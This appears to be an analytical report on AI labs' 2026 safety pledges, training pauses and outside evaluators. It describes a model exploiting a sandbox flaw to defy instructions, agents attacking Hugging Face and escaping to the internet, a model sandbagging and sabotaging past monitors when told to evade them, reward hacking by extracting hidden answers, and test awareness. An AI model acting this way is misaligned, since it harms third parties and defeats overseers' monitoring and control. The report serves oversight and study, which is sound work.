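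Critics answer that Anthropic is one of the companies setting the pace. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, listed the lost promise alongside Anthropic's $500 billion in computing deals and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In November 2026 Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning about uncontrollable systems in public while telling potential investors that AI that can build itself is the company's competitive advantage. The claim about investors is Tegmark's own, from a statement summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

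Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company might achieve little, or even do harm. But in arguing this, it treats its rivals' speed as fixed, even though they also watch Anthropic and can cite its progress as their reason not to stop. If every lab promises to pause only when the others do, they can all keep that promise without any of them pausing.

Dario Amodei replied to Calvin by listing decisions in which Anthropic had given something up, including delaying Mythos, its dispute with the Pentagon and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These are good evidence that the company will sometimes put its principles ahead of money. They don't replace the promise, because outsiders could have relied on it before they knew what Anthropic would decide.

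Anthropic also gave up more than its argument required. It wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it could have kept the promise and added an exception for when a careless rival was about to take the lead.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI has a narrower exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that an adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

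The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition, because outsiders would know when OpenAI had lowered its requirements and could ask why. Still, the clause ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful serious competitor. If that competitor has almost none, OpenAI could greatly weaken its own and still have stronger ones. The clause also requires a judgement that overall risk will not rise, which OpenAI makes itself.

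OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce when this consideration was decisive.

### A threshold Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic's new policy sets a threshold for automated AI research that is met if AI could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automation.

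In an early version of its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On November 10, 2026, it amended the prospectus to say that it had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it was judging by the future models it expects and its "overall rate of progress", not by anything its current models had done. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had published an assessment concluding that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain."

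The earlier policy would have required Anthropic to provide specific safeguards once a model crossed a comparable threshold, and to pause if it could not. The firmest new duty in version 3.4 is an outside review, which is required only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a safety researcher would need. If no existing model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic could argue that this duty does not yet apply.

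Announcing the result at all, just before its stock market listing, counts in Anthropic's favour. In July it had narrowed the definition of the threshold to exclude AI tools that only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, but it still declared the threshold met. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relays a TechCrunch report from before the declaration that Anthropic was considering another update to the RSP, to preserve human control over frontier model development. According to Techkoll, the Financial Times reported on the eve of the listing that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.

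### Changing the rules, or forgetting to

A lab that finds its framework inconvenient can amend it instead of breaking it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may not hear of a weaker rule until it is in force. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises on amendments and the chief executive decides, though the board may reverse his decisions. A month's notice of any change that loosens a requirement would place little burden on the companies and would give employees, trustees and outsiders time to object.

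Many amendments are reasonable, even when they relax a rule. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that a rushed schedule produced worse tests. In July 2026 it stopped promising to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised instead to show them to at least 200 employees, explaining that a growing company has to guard sensitive information more closely. But staff who see the unredacted reports are also the people who can object if the public version hides too much. Other changes have tightened the policy. In April 2026, for example, an amendment let the trust approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers.

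OpenAI promised to "review and potentially update" the Preparedness Framework at least once a year. A review was therefore due by mid-April 2026, but OpenAI had published no new version by early September. It may have reviewed the framework and left it unchanged, since it promised only a potential update. But even a quick review should have caught that the framework still describes OpenAI as it was before the restructuring, with no mention of two boards. In a separate document on its legal duties, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

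## Pauses and withheld releases in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta announced in 2026 that they had stopped some training, restricted a model or withheld one from release. OpenAI made most of these decisions, and its models also caused the year's best-known accident, the Hugging Face break-in.

The pauses affected two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, it attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. RL can itself be hazardous because the model often has tools and can act on other computers.

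| Decision | What led to it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos | The model's hacking abilities | From April |
| OpenAI stops internal use of a long-running model | The model got around its restrictions | Undisclosed; over by early July |
| OpenAI halts RL on models meant for release | Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks |
| OpenAI holds back its largest RL run | Hugging Face break-in and early results from Astra | Until August 28 |
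| OpenAI pauses Astra work that lacks stronger controls | Signs of Critical hacking ability | From August 7; release on September 3 |
| Anthropic halts outside cyber evaluations and some RL | Followed unauthorised access by Claude during tests | Several weeks |
| Meta delays a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI stops training and tool use by its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days, to October 1 |
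| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its instructions in tests | OpenAI still cited it as held back on November 18 |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | A higher internal standard | At least six weeks, to January |

### A model that looked for ways out

OpenAI's first pause affected only its own staff. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had recently disproved a conjecture in mathematics. The model kept trying when it reached the limits of its sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a model from other systems, whereas earlier models usually gave up. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public post on the software site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding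 a weakness in the sandbox and posted the results publicly.

OpenAI stopped using the model internally after this and similar incidents. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, because each step could look acceptable by itself. Then it restored limited access. OpenAI did not say who ordered the pause, when it began or how long it lasted, but by July 20 the model had been back in use for several weeks.

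To check the repairs, OpenAI replayed some of the earlier episodes with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that timed out but would otherwise have shut down every process the model had permission to stop. Outsiders couldn't check the replay, but there was public evidence of the GitHub post, because other entrants saw the model's method there and used it in their own submissions.

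This pause did OpenAI little harm, since no customer was waiting for the model. The company also learned early from it that its sandboxes might not contain a persistent model.

### What OpenAI missed before Hugging Face

The Hugging Face break-in followed within weeks. OpenAI had resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, despite the warning signs of May and early July. With the dates in OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the rest of the sequence was:

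- **July 11 to 13:** Agents under test attack Hugging Face.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- **July 20:** OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible, and moves to contain them.

OpenAI therefore began to contain the agents a week after the attack had ended, and four days after the victim had made it public.

Better monitoring could have caught the agents in time. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, in the replay the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have given the team a long time to shut the agents down, although a live emergency is harder to handle than a replay.

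OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the safeguards the company already used for customers at the time would have prevented the incident, according to its own later testing. OpenAI had concentrated its internal monitoring on staff use of frontier models and on frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every test in which a model had tools.

### The August halts

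After the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any task that let them execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon allowed code execution again in a restricted form, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and delayed its largest planned RL run for longer.

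The public heard about the two-week halt on August 18. OpenAI described it in the past tense, and smaller training runs were already going ahead, so nobody outside the company could have checked the halt while it was happening. OpenAI also published no start date. Some coverage, such as ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), presented the halt as a step OpenAI was about to take.

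The halt was also partial, though some headlines were less careful about this. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, a newsletter from the same month, states, "This is not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products."

OpenAI used the time to better isolate its test environments from the internet and from one another. It also required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model at the time, uses tools. If the monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule may matter more than the halt itself, because staff no longer have to prove that an activity is dangerous before pausing it.

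OpenAI restarted the large RL run on August 28 after putting its new requirements in place, and continued to hold back some smaller experiments. It has not disclosed who made any of these decisions or whether the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) approved the restart.

### Astra, from first alarm to release

While OpenAI was still repairing its test environments, it got worrying results from an upcoming model, Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face break-in. On the evening of August 6, after several days of tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of hacking ability. It published that conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

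OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and added monitoring to all agentic uses of the model. A White House official confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the release. That confirmation doesn't establish that anyone in government checked which work had stopped.

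By August 18, some Astra training and evaluation met the new requirements and was running. Many other tasks remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

On September 1 OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, its first model at that level. The evidence came from three kinds of test:

- On a public benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100 per cent.
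- Astra might have seen some of those answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
- Experts set Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found ways through the defences of both.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement and two days after the designation. It restricted access only for advanced cybersecurity work, which was open at first to a small group of testers. More defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a version with stronger refusals and more monitoring.

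OpenAI reported large improvements in those safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick a model into helping with attacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra tried it in none.

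But OpenAI also published a result that weakened its case for release. OpenAI monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, and has described this monitoring as the second layer of defence in case training fails. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that the testers had instructed Astra to hide, and that it breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, monitoring was less reliable for Astra than for its predecessor.

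### The missing standard for a Critical model

Not For Private Gain accuses OpenAI of improvising its protections for Astra. It bases the accusation on the Preparedness Framework, which requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI has some good answers to this. In 2025 it wrote only that it "expect[ed]" to update the framework before any model became Critical, which is a forecast and not quite a promise. The framework also required it to start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding, and OpenAI announced such work within a day of its first conclusion. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and the rule doesn't require it to put the specification in the framework itself.

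It is less clear whether OpenAI halted development at all. It paused the Astra work that fell short of its new controls and let the rest continue. If the duty to halt began only with the formal designation on September 1, OpenAI did not have to halt, because it had already described its safeguards by then. If the duty began on August 7, when OpenAI could no longer rule out that the model was Critical, a partial pause satisfied the rule only if the controls announced that day counted as the required specification of safeguards. OpenAI listed measures such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, but did not say what level of protection they had to reach.

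OpenAI came closest to stating a Critical standard on September 1, when it wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from carrying out certain attacks with Astra and must be able to "rapidly detect and contain" dangerous actions by the model itself. It gave no figure for either requirement, and in the same post it concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI probably stayed within the wording of its framework. But a standard is most useful when a company writes it before knowing which product must meet it, and OpenAI wrote this one when the model was already finished. It also knew that the framework was out of date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that a rewrite was under way, yet two weeks later the company judged Astra fit for release under the old text. Waiting for the new text would have delayed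 the launch, perhaps only briefly, and would have let the SSC judge Astra against a more definite standard than "sufficiently minimize".

### The September escape

OpenAI restarted its large RL run on August 28. About three weeks later, another model used a configuration error during training to reach the live internet. It then gained access to a public chatbot, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by InfoCom.

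This time, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. Detection was much better than in July, when OpenAI took a week to link its agents to an attack that had already ended. But OpenAI's August repairs to containment, designed to keep risky work off the internet, had still failed.

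OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and other work in which they used tools. An Associated Press story, carried by KQED as *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, instead linked the pause to the agents' unexpected behavior on federal government websites over the summer, which OpenAI had disclosed hours before news of the pause. But according to OpenAI's later account, the pause began 11 days before October 1, or about September 20. That was when the model escaped, several days before OpenAI disclosed the behavior on government sites.

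OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again. It tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's findings that the agents discovered previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed RL training and internal use on October 1. It reported finding no way out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out escapes that are harder or that the monitors would detect.

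OpenAI alone judged whether its condition for resuming had been met, and the public did not learn of the restart until three weeks later, on October 23. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety organisations, had published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that they had not verified the fixes.

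One lasting change is that OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, also describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI says these decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC. That wording makes both checks optional, and after this year's events they should be mandatory.

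### GPT-6.1 Astra stays in the laboratory

On September 28, during that pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions and authority, or for accurately telling users what work it had done.

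Jain described a trade-off with "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, which customers would presumably like. But a model that persists through obstacles may also persist when the obstacle is a security restriction, as OpenAI's long-running model had done in the spring or early summer.

This is the clearest example of caution among OpenAI's decisions, because the company withheld a nearly finished product after a test result and before any known harm from that model. Anyone can confirm that the model didn't go on sale in October as planned, but the test results and the passing level are not public, so outsiders can't tell how badly it failed. The financial cost is also unclear. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and holding back an improved version costs much less than having no new model.

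### Anthropic and Meta

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that Astra might be the first public example of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. That may be right if it means slowing development, but Anthropic had restricted access to the whole of Claude Mythos for much the same reason in April, four months before the Astra delay.

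In August, Anthropic at first distanced itself from OpenAI's problems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safety guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, although the company had disclosed in July that Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. But on August 31, less than two weeks after the article, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

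On November 30 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that the two main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and to improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

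No promise in Anthropic's safety policy clearly required this, so the company seems to have done more than it pledged. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it is also moving over 100 more employees to safety work, including some senior technical leaders. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Outsiders can't yet check any of this. A planned start date for pretraining is private, and a company could call an ordinary slip in its schedule a safety delay. Named evaluators with access to the original schedule could rule that out.

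Meta has disclosed the least. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but the public doesn't know how long the delay lasted or what Meta changed. Meta had also disclosed an autonomous hack by one of its models during the summer, and it isn't clear whether the hack and the delay are connected.

### What the delays cost

No company has published a figure for lost revenue. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". At the end of November it said that its later pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had no assurance that other labs applied comparable standards. The clearest figure is for monitoring, an ongoing expense, unlike a pause, which OpenAI estimated at roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

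The other main drawback of pausing is lost time. Amodei argues that six weeks is substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. OpenAI's pauses were shorter, but it had several in one summer. Some overlapped, so adding up their lengths would overstate the total time paused.

OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would also sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that when a business uses the model through its own software, the task stops.

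### Did the pledges cause the pauses?

The Astra case is the best evidence that pledges can work. OpenAI published its definition of Critical hacking ability in April 2025, before it knew which model would reach that level or how much money would depend on it. When Astra's test results came close to the definition, staff had to address whether the model met it, and OpenAI slowed work and told the public within a day. Without a threshold, executives could have treated the same results as good news about a strong product. They might have delayed Astra anyway, since a hacking scandal after release would have been very expensive, but the written definition made the risk harder to ignore.

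Harm or a near miss better explains the other OpenAI pauses. The company stopped internal use of its long-running model after the model escaped its sandbox, halted reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face break-in, and paused again after the September escape. Employees had seen warning signs since May, but the work continued. Nothing suggests that the framework prompted anyone to stop the tests before the break-in.

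Commercial motives are harder to separate from caution, because both often lead to the same decision. Better security protects the public from stolen models and also protects a company's most valuable property. Restricting a powerful model may prevent attacks while advertising how powerful it is. Anthropic apparently felt that it was ahead of its competitors when it restricted Mythos, which would have made it easier to wait. The delays may still reflect real caution, but they are weak evidence of what a company would do if it were behind, had suffered no incident and stood to gain nothing from waiting.

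Anthropic's pretraining delay comes closest to meeting that test, since the company says there was no incident. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is also hard to attribute to damage the model had already done, although it came during a public uproar about the company's agents. Altman wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". The Astra decision was a limited unilateral step, and it counts against the argument that a company can never risk slowing down alone.

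### The case against slowing down

Some influential people think the companies are too cautious, or that others are drawing the wrong lesson from their caution. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, calls warnings of human extinction "doomsday narratives". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, accepts that some caution is warranted but says the warnings are "becoming a panic". President Trump has called the idea that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax".

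Sacks also believes that AI companies should manage safety risks themselves. Companies did this when they paused in 2026, and someone who shares his view could support every pause but oppose a law requiring them. The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for this position because the company managing the risk missed its own warnings and another company was harmed.

A more practical objection is that American delays could let China overtake the United States. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. An 11-day pause would use little of that, and even a six-week delay would leave most of it. But repeated delays could use it up, and OpenAI expects to pause again. However, a lead is worth less if a rival can steal the model, and the security of its weights was one of Anthropic's main reasons for waiting.

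Delay can also hurt people who would use a model for defence. If Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected software, those flaws may go unrepaired for as long as defenders can't use it. This is a serious reason to keep pauses short and to give trusted defenders early access, as OpenAI planned to do through Daybreak Blue. But a pause doesn't have to stop defensive work. While testing its own containment in September, OpenAI found that a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. The developers had corrected the underlying error in February, but they hadn't realised that it was a security problem or released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the problem.

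## Outside evaluators: what they may see and publish

When OpenAI resumed training its most capable models in October 2026, it alone judged that its defences were good enough. An outside evaluator could give the public a second opinion on such a judgement, but only if the company lets the evaluator see the evidence and publish the findings.

Outsiders do four kinds of work at AI companies:

- In a model test, the evaluator gets access to a model, sets it tasks and reports how it performed.
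- In a review of a risk report, the evaluator reads the company's written argument that its models are safe enough and judges whether the evidence supports it.
- In an audit, the evaluator checks the company's safety claims, and compares its systems and practices with relevant standards, using deep access to non-public information. This is the definition that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).
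- An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with continuing access to its systems and staff.

The work of an evaluator embedded in a company can range from auditing whether the company follows its own safety framework to studying one training run for the whole stay.

### What a model test can establish

In June 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, reported on its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tries to measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol made this difficult by cheating. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

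The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if they counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but that conclusion relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

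A model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an experiment by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its release, to see whether it would fail on purpose. The model answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of the samples its reasoning showed signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested. Good behaviour when a model suspects a test is weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

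Timing is another limitation. Evaluators have usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final model could not have caught that incident. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which an evaluator who has only the model can't check.

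### Looking at the company as well as the model

METR tried a broader approach in early 2026, assessing the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. It designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, independent of product launches. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but xAI did not. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning.

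The companies decided what METR could disclose of their non-public information. METR told readers that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. This practice is useful because redacting a trade secret matters much less to the public than redacting the reason for a conclusion.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's accounts of its risks. In March, METR (2026) published its review of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, after reading an unredacted copy. In May, it assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little catastrophic risk through automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what the reviewers saw: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate wherever its conclusions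 depended on non-public evidence.

Both times, METR published separate reviews of the original report and a later version, so readers can compare its opinions of the two. Reviewers can find a gap in an argument this way, but they work mainly from what the company gives them and may never learn of a bad test result that nobody at the company mentions.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The paper's contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the organisations that OpenAI later chose as embedded assessors.

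| Level | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, the best practice of January 2026 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Whether the company as a whole manages its risks well |
| AAL-2, a near-term goal for leading companies | A fuller picture of risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | That the company has not seriously deceived the auditors |
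| AAL-3, not yet feasible | More about the company's systems and decisions, with fewer assumptions | That serious deception is impossible |
| AAL-4, not yet feasible | That the company has not deceived the auditors in any way that matters | Future safety, if the models or practices later change |

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol seems to fit AAL-1. An embedded team could reach AAL-2 if it had enough access and studied the whole company, but embedding alone doesn't guarantee that access or scope. No arrangement that AI companies have announced could rule out a determined attempt to deceive the evaluators.

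Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds, and withdraw it when those conditions change. They also want standard terms for all auditors, so that a company can't shop around for a favourable auditor.

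### A report that OpenAI could have blocked

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a warning about METR's independence. METR did the work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and intellectual property. METR says the review did not lead it to change any conclusions, or anything else it considered problematic to change.

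When METR evaluated OpenAI's model, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The report deserves more trust because of that warning, but the contract still gave OpenAI the final say over part of it.

OpenAI's contracts normally restricted what outside evaluators could publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from these contracts. Under the terms shown, evaluators needed written approval before they published. Confidential information included the answers of unreleased models, the evaluators' own work and the terms of the contract. An evaluator could therefore need OpenAI's permission to describe a contract it found too restrictive.

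OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors, though some declined. It said payment never depended on the results. Even so, an evaluator that relies on a company for much of its income has a reason to want another contract.

Some company control over publication is reasonable. METR supports letting companies check reports for sensitive details disclosed by accident, since they may otherwise share less with evaluators. The danger is that a fact about how a model works can be both a trade secret and the main evidence that the model is unsafe.

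### Two promises in September

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators as the first step in a wider proposal to pace AI development. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access". The phrase is fairly specific, since employees can usually read internal discussions, ask colleagues unplanned questions and follow up on something odd outside their own project.

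Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published at the end of September 2026, welcomed the commitments but warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on companies' decisions.

In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control during negotiations over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

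### Anthropic's terms

Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risks, incidents and its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the withheld information.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. The third tier, which METR has, adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second.

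Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face and others in October.

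Six METR evaluators is a very small team for Anthropic, which has about 5,300 employees, or roughly 880 per evaluator. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that large banks get teams of resident examiners and an established process. He thinks the METR staff will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that "something goes unreviewed". John Strand, who owns another security company, called the agreement "exactly the type of oversight and transparency people have been asking for".

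Anthropic also keeps customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models off limits. Each exclusion has an obvious justification, but could matter in practice:

- Customer data could show how often people misuse Claude despite its safeguards. Anthropic has to protect its customers' privacy, but METR may have to rely on the company's summaries.
- Legal privilege protects communications with lawyers. If lawyers lead the investigation of an incident, some of the most useful documents about it may be out of METR's reach.
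- A model's architecture can affect how easily people can monitor its reasoning. METR may find that monitoring has become less reliable without being able to establish why.

Anthropic chose METR, set the tiers and decides who belongs in each. Losing access would be awkward for METR, although its reputation depends on its willingness to publish bad news. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can already approve the company's choice of outside reviewers for its risk reports. Giving the trust a similar role in choosing embedded evaluators and in any decision to end their access would make the evaluators less dependent on the executives they assess.

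### OpenAI's four pilots

On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

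| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Subversion by models and its detection | One large RL run; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement | OpenAI's alignment tests after initial training | Model internals during training |
| Duration | Unclear | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
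| Access to staff | Works in Anthropic's offices; interview rules unclear | People OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Unclear | Researchers OpenAI approves | Works with OpenAI's researchers; limits unclear |
| Right to publish | Yes, with no veto over findings | Two reports | Yes, after redaction | Yes, but only about released models | Yes, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
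| Redaction | Narrowly defined; METR can object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| Payment | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None; OpenAI provides computing and equipment | Unclear |
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | OpenAI |

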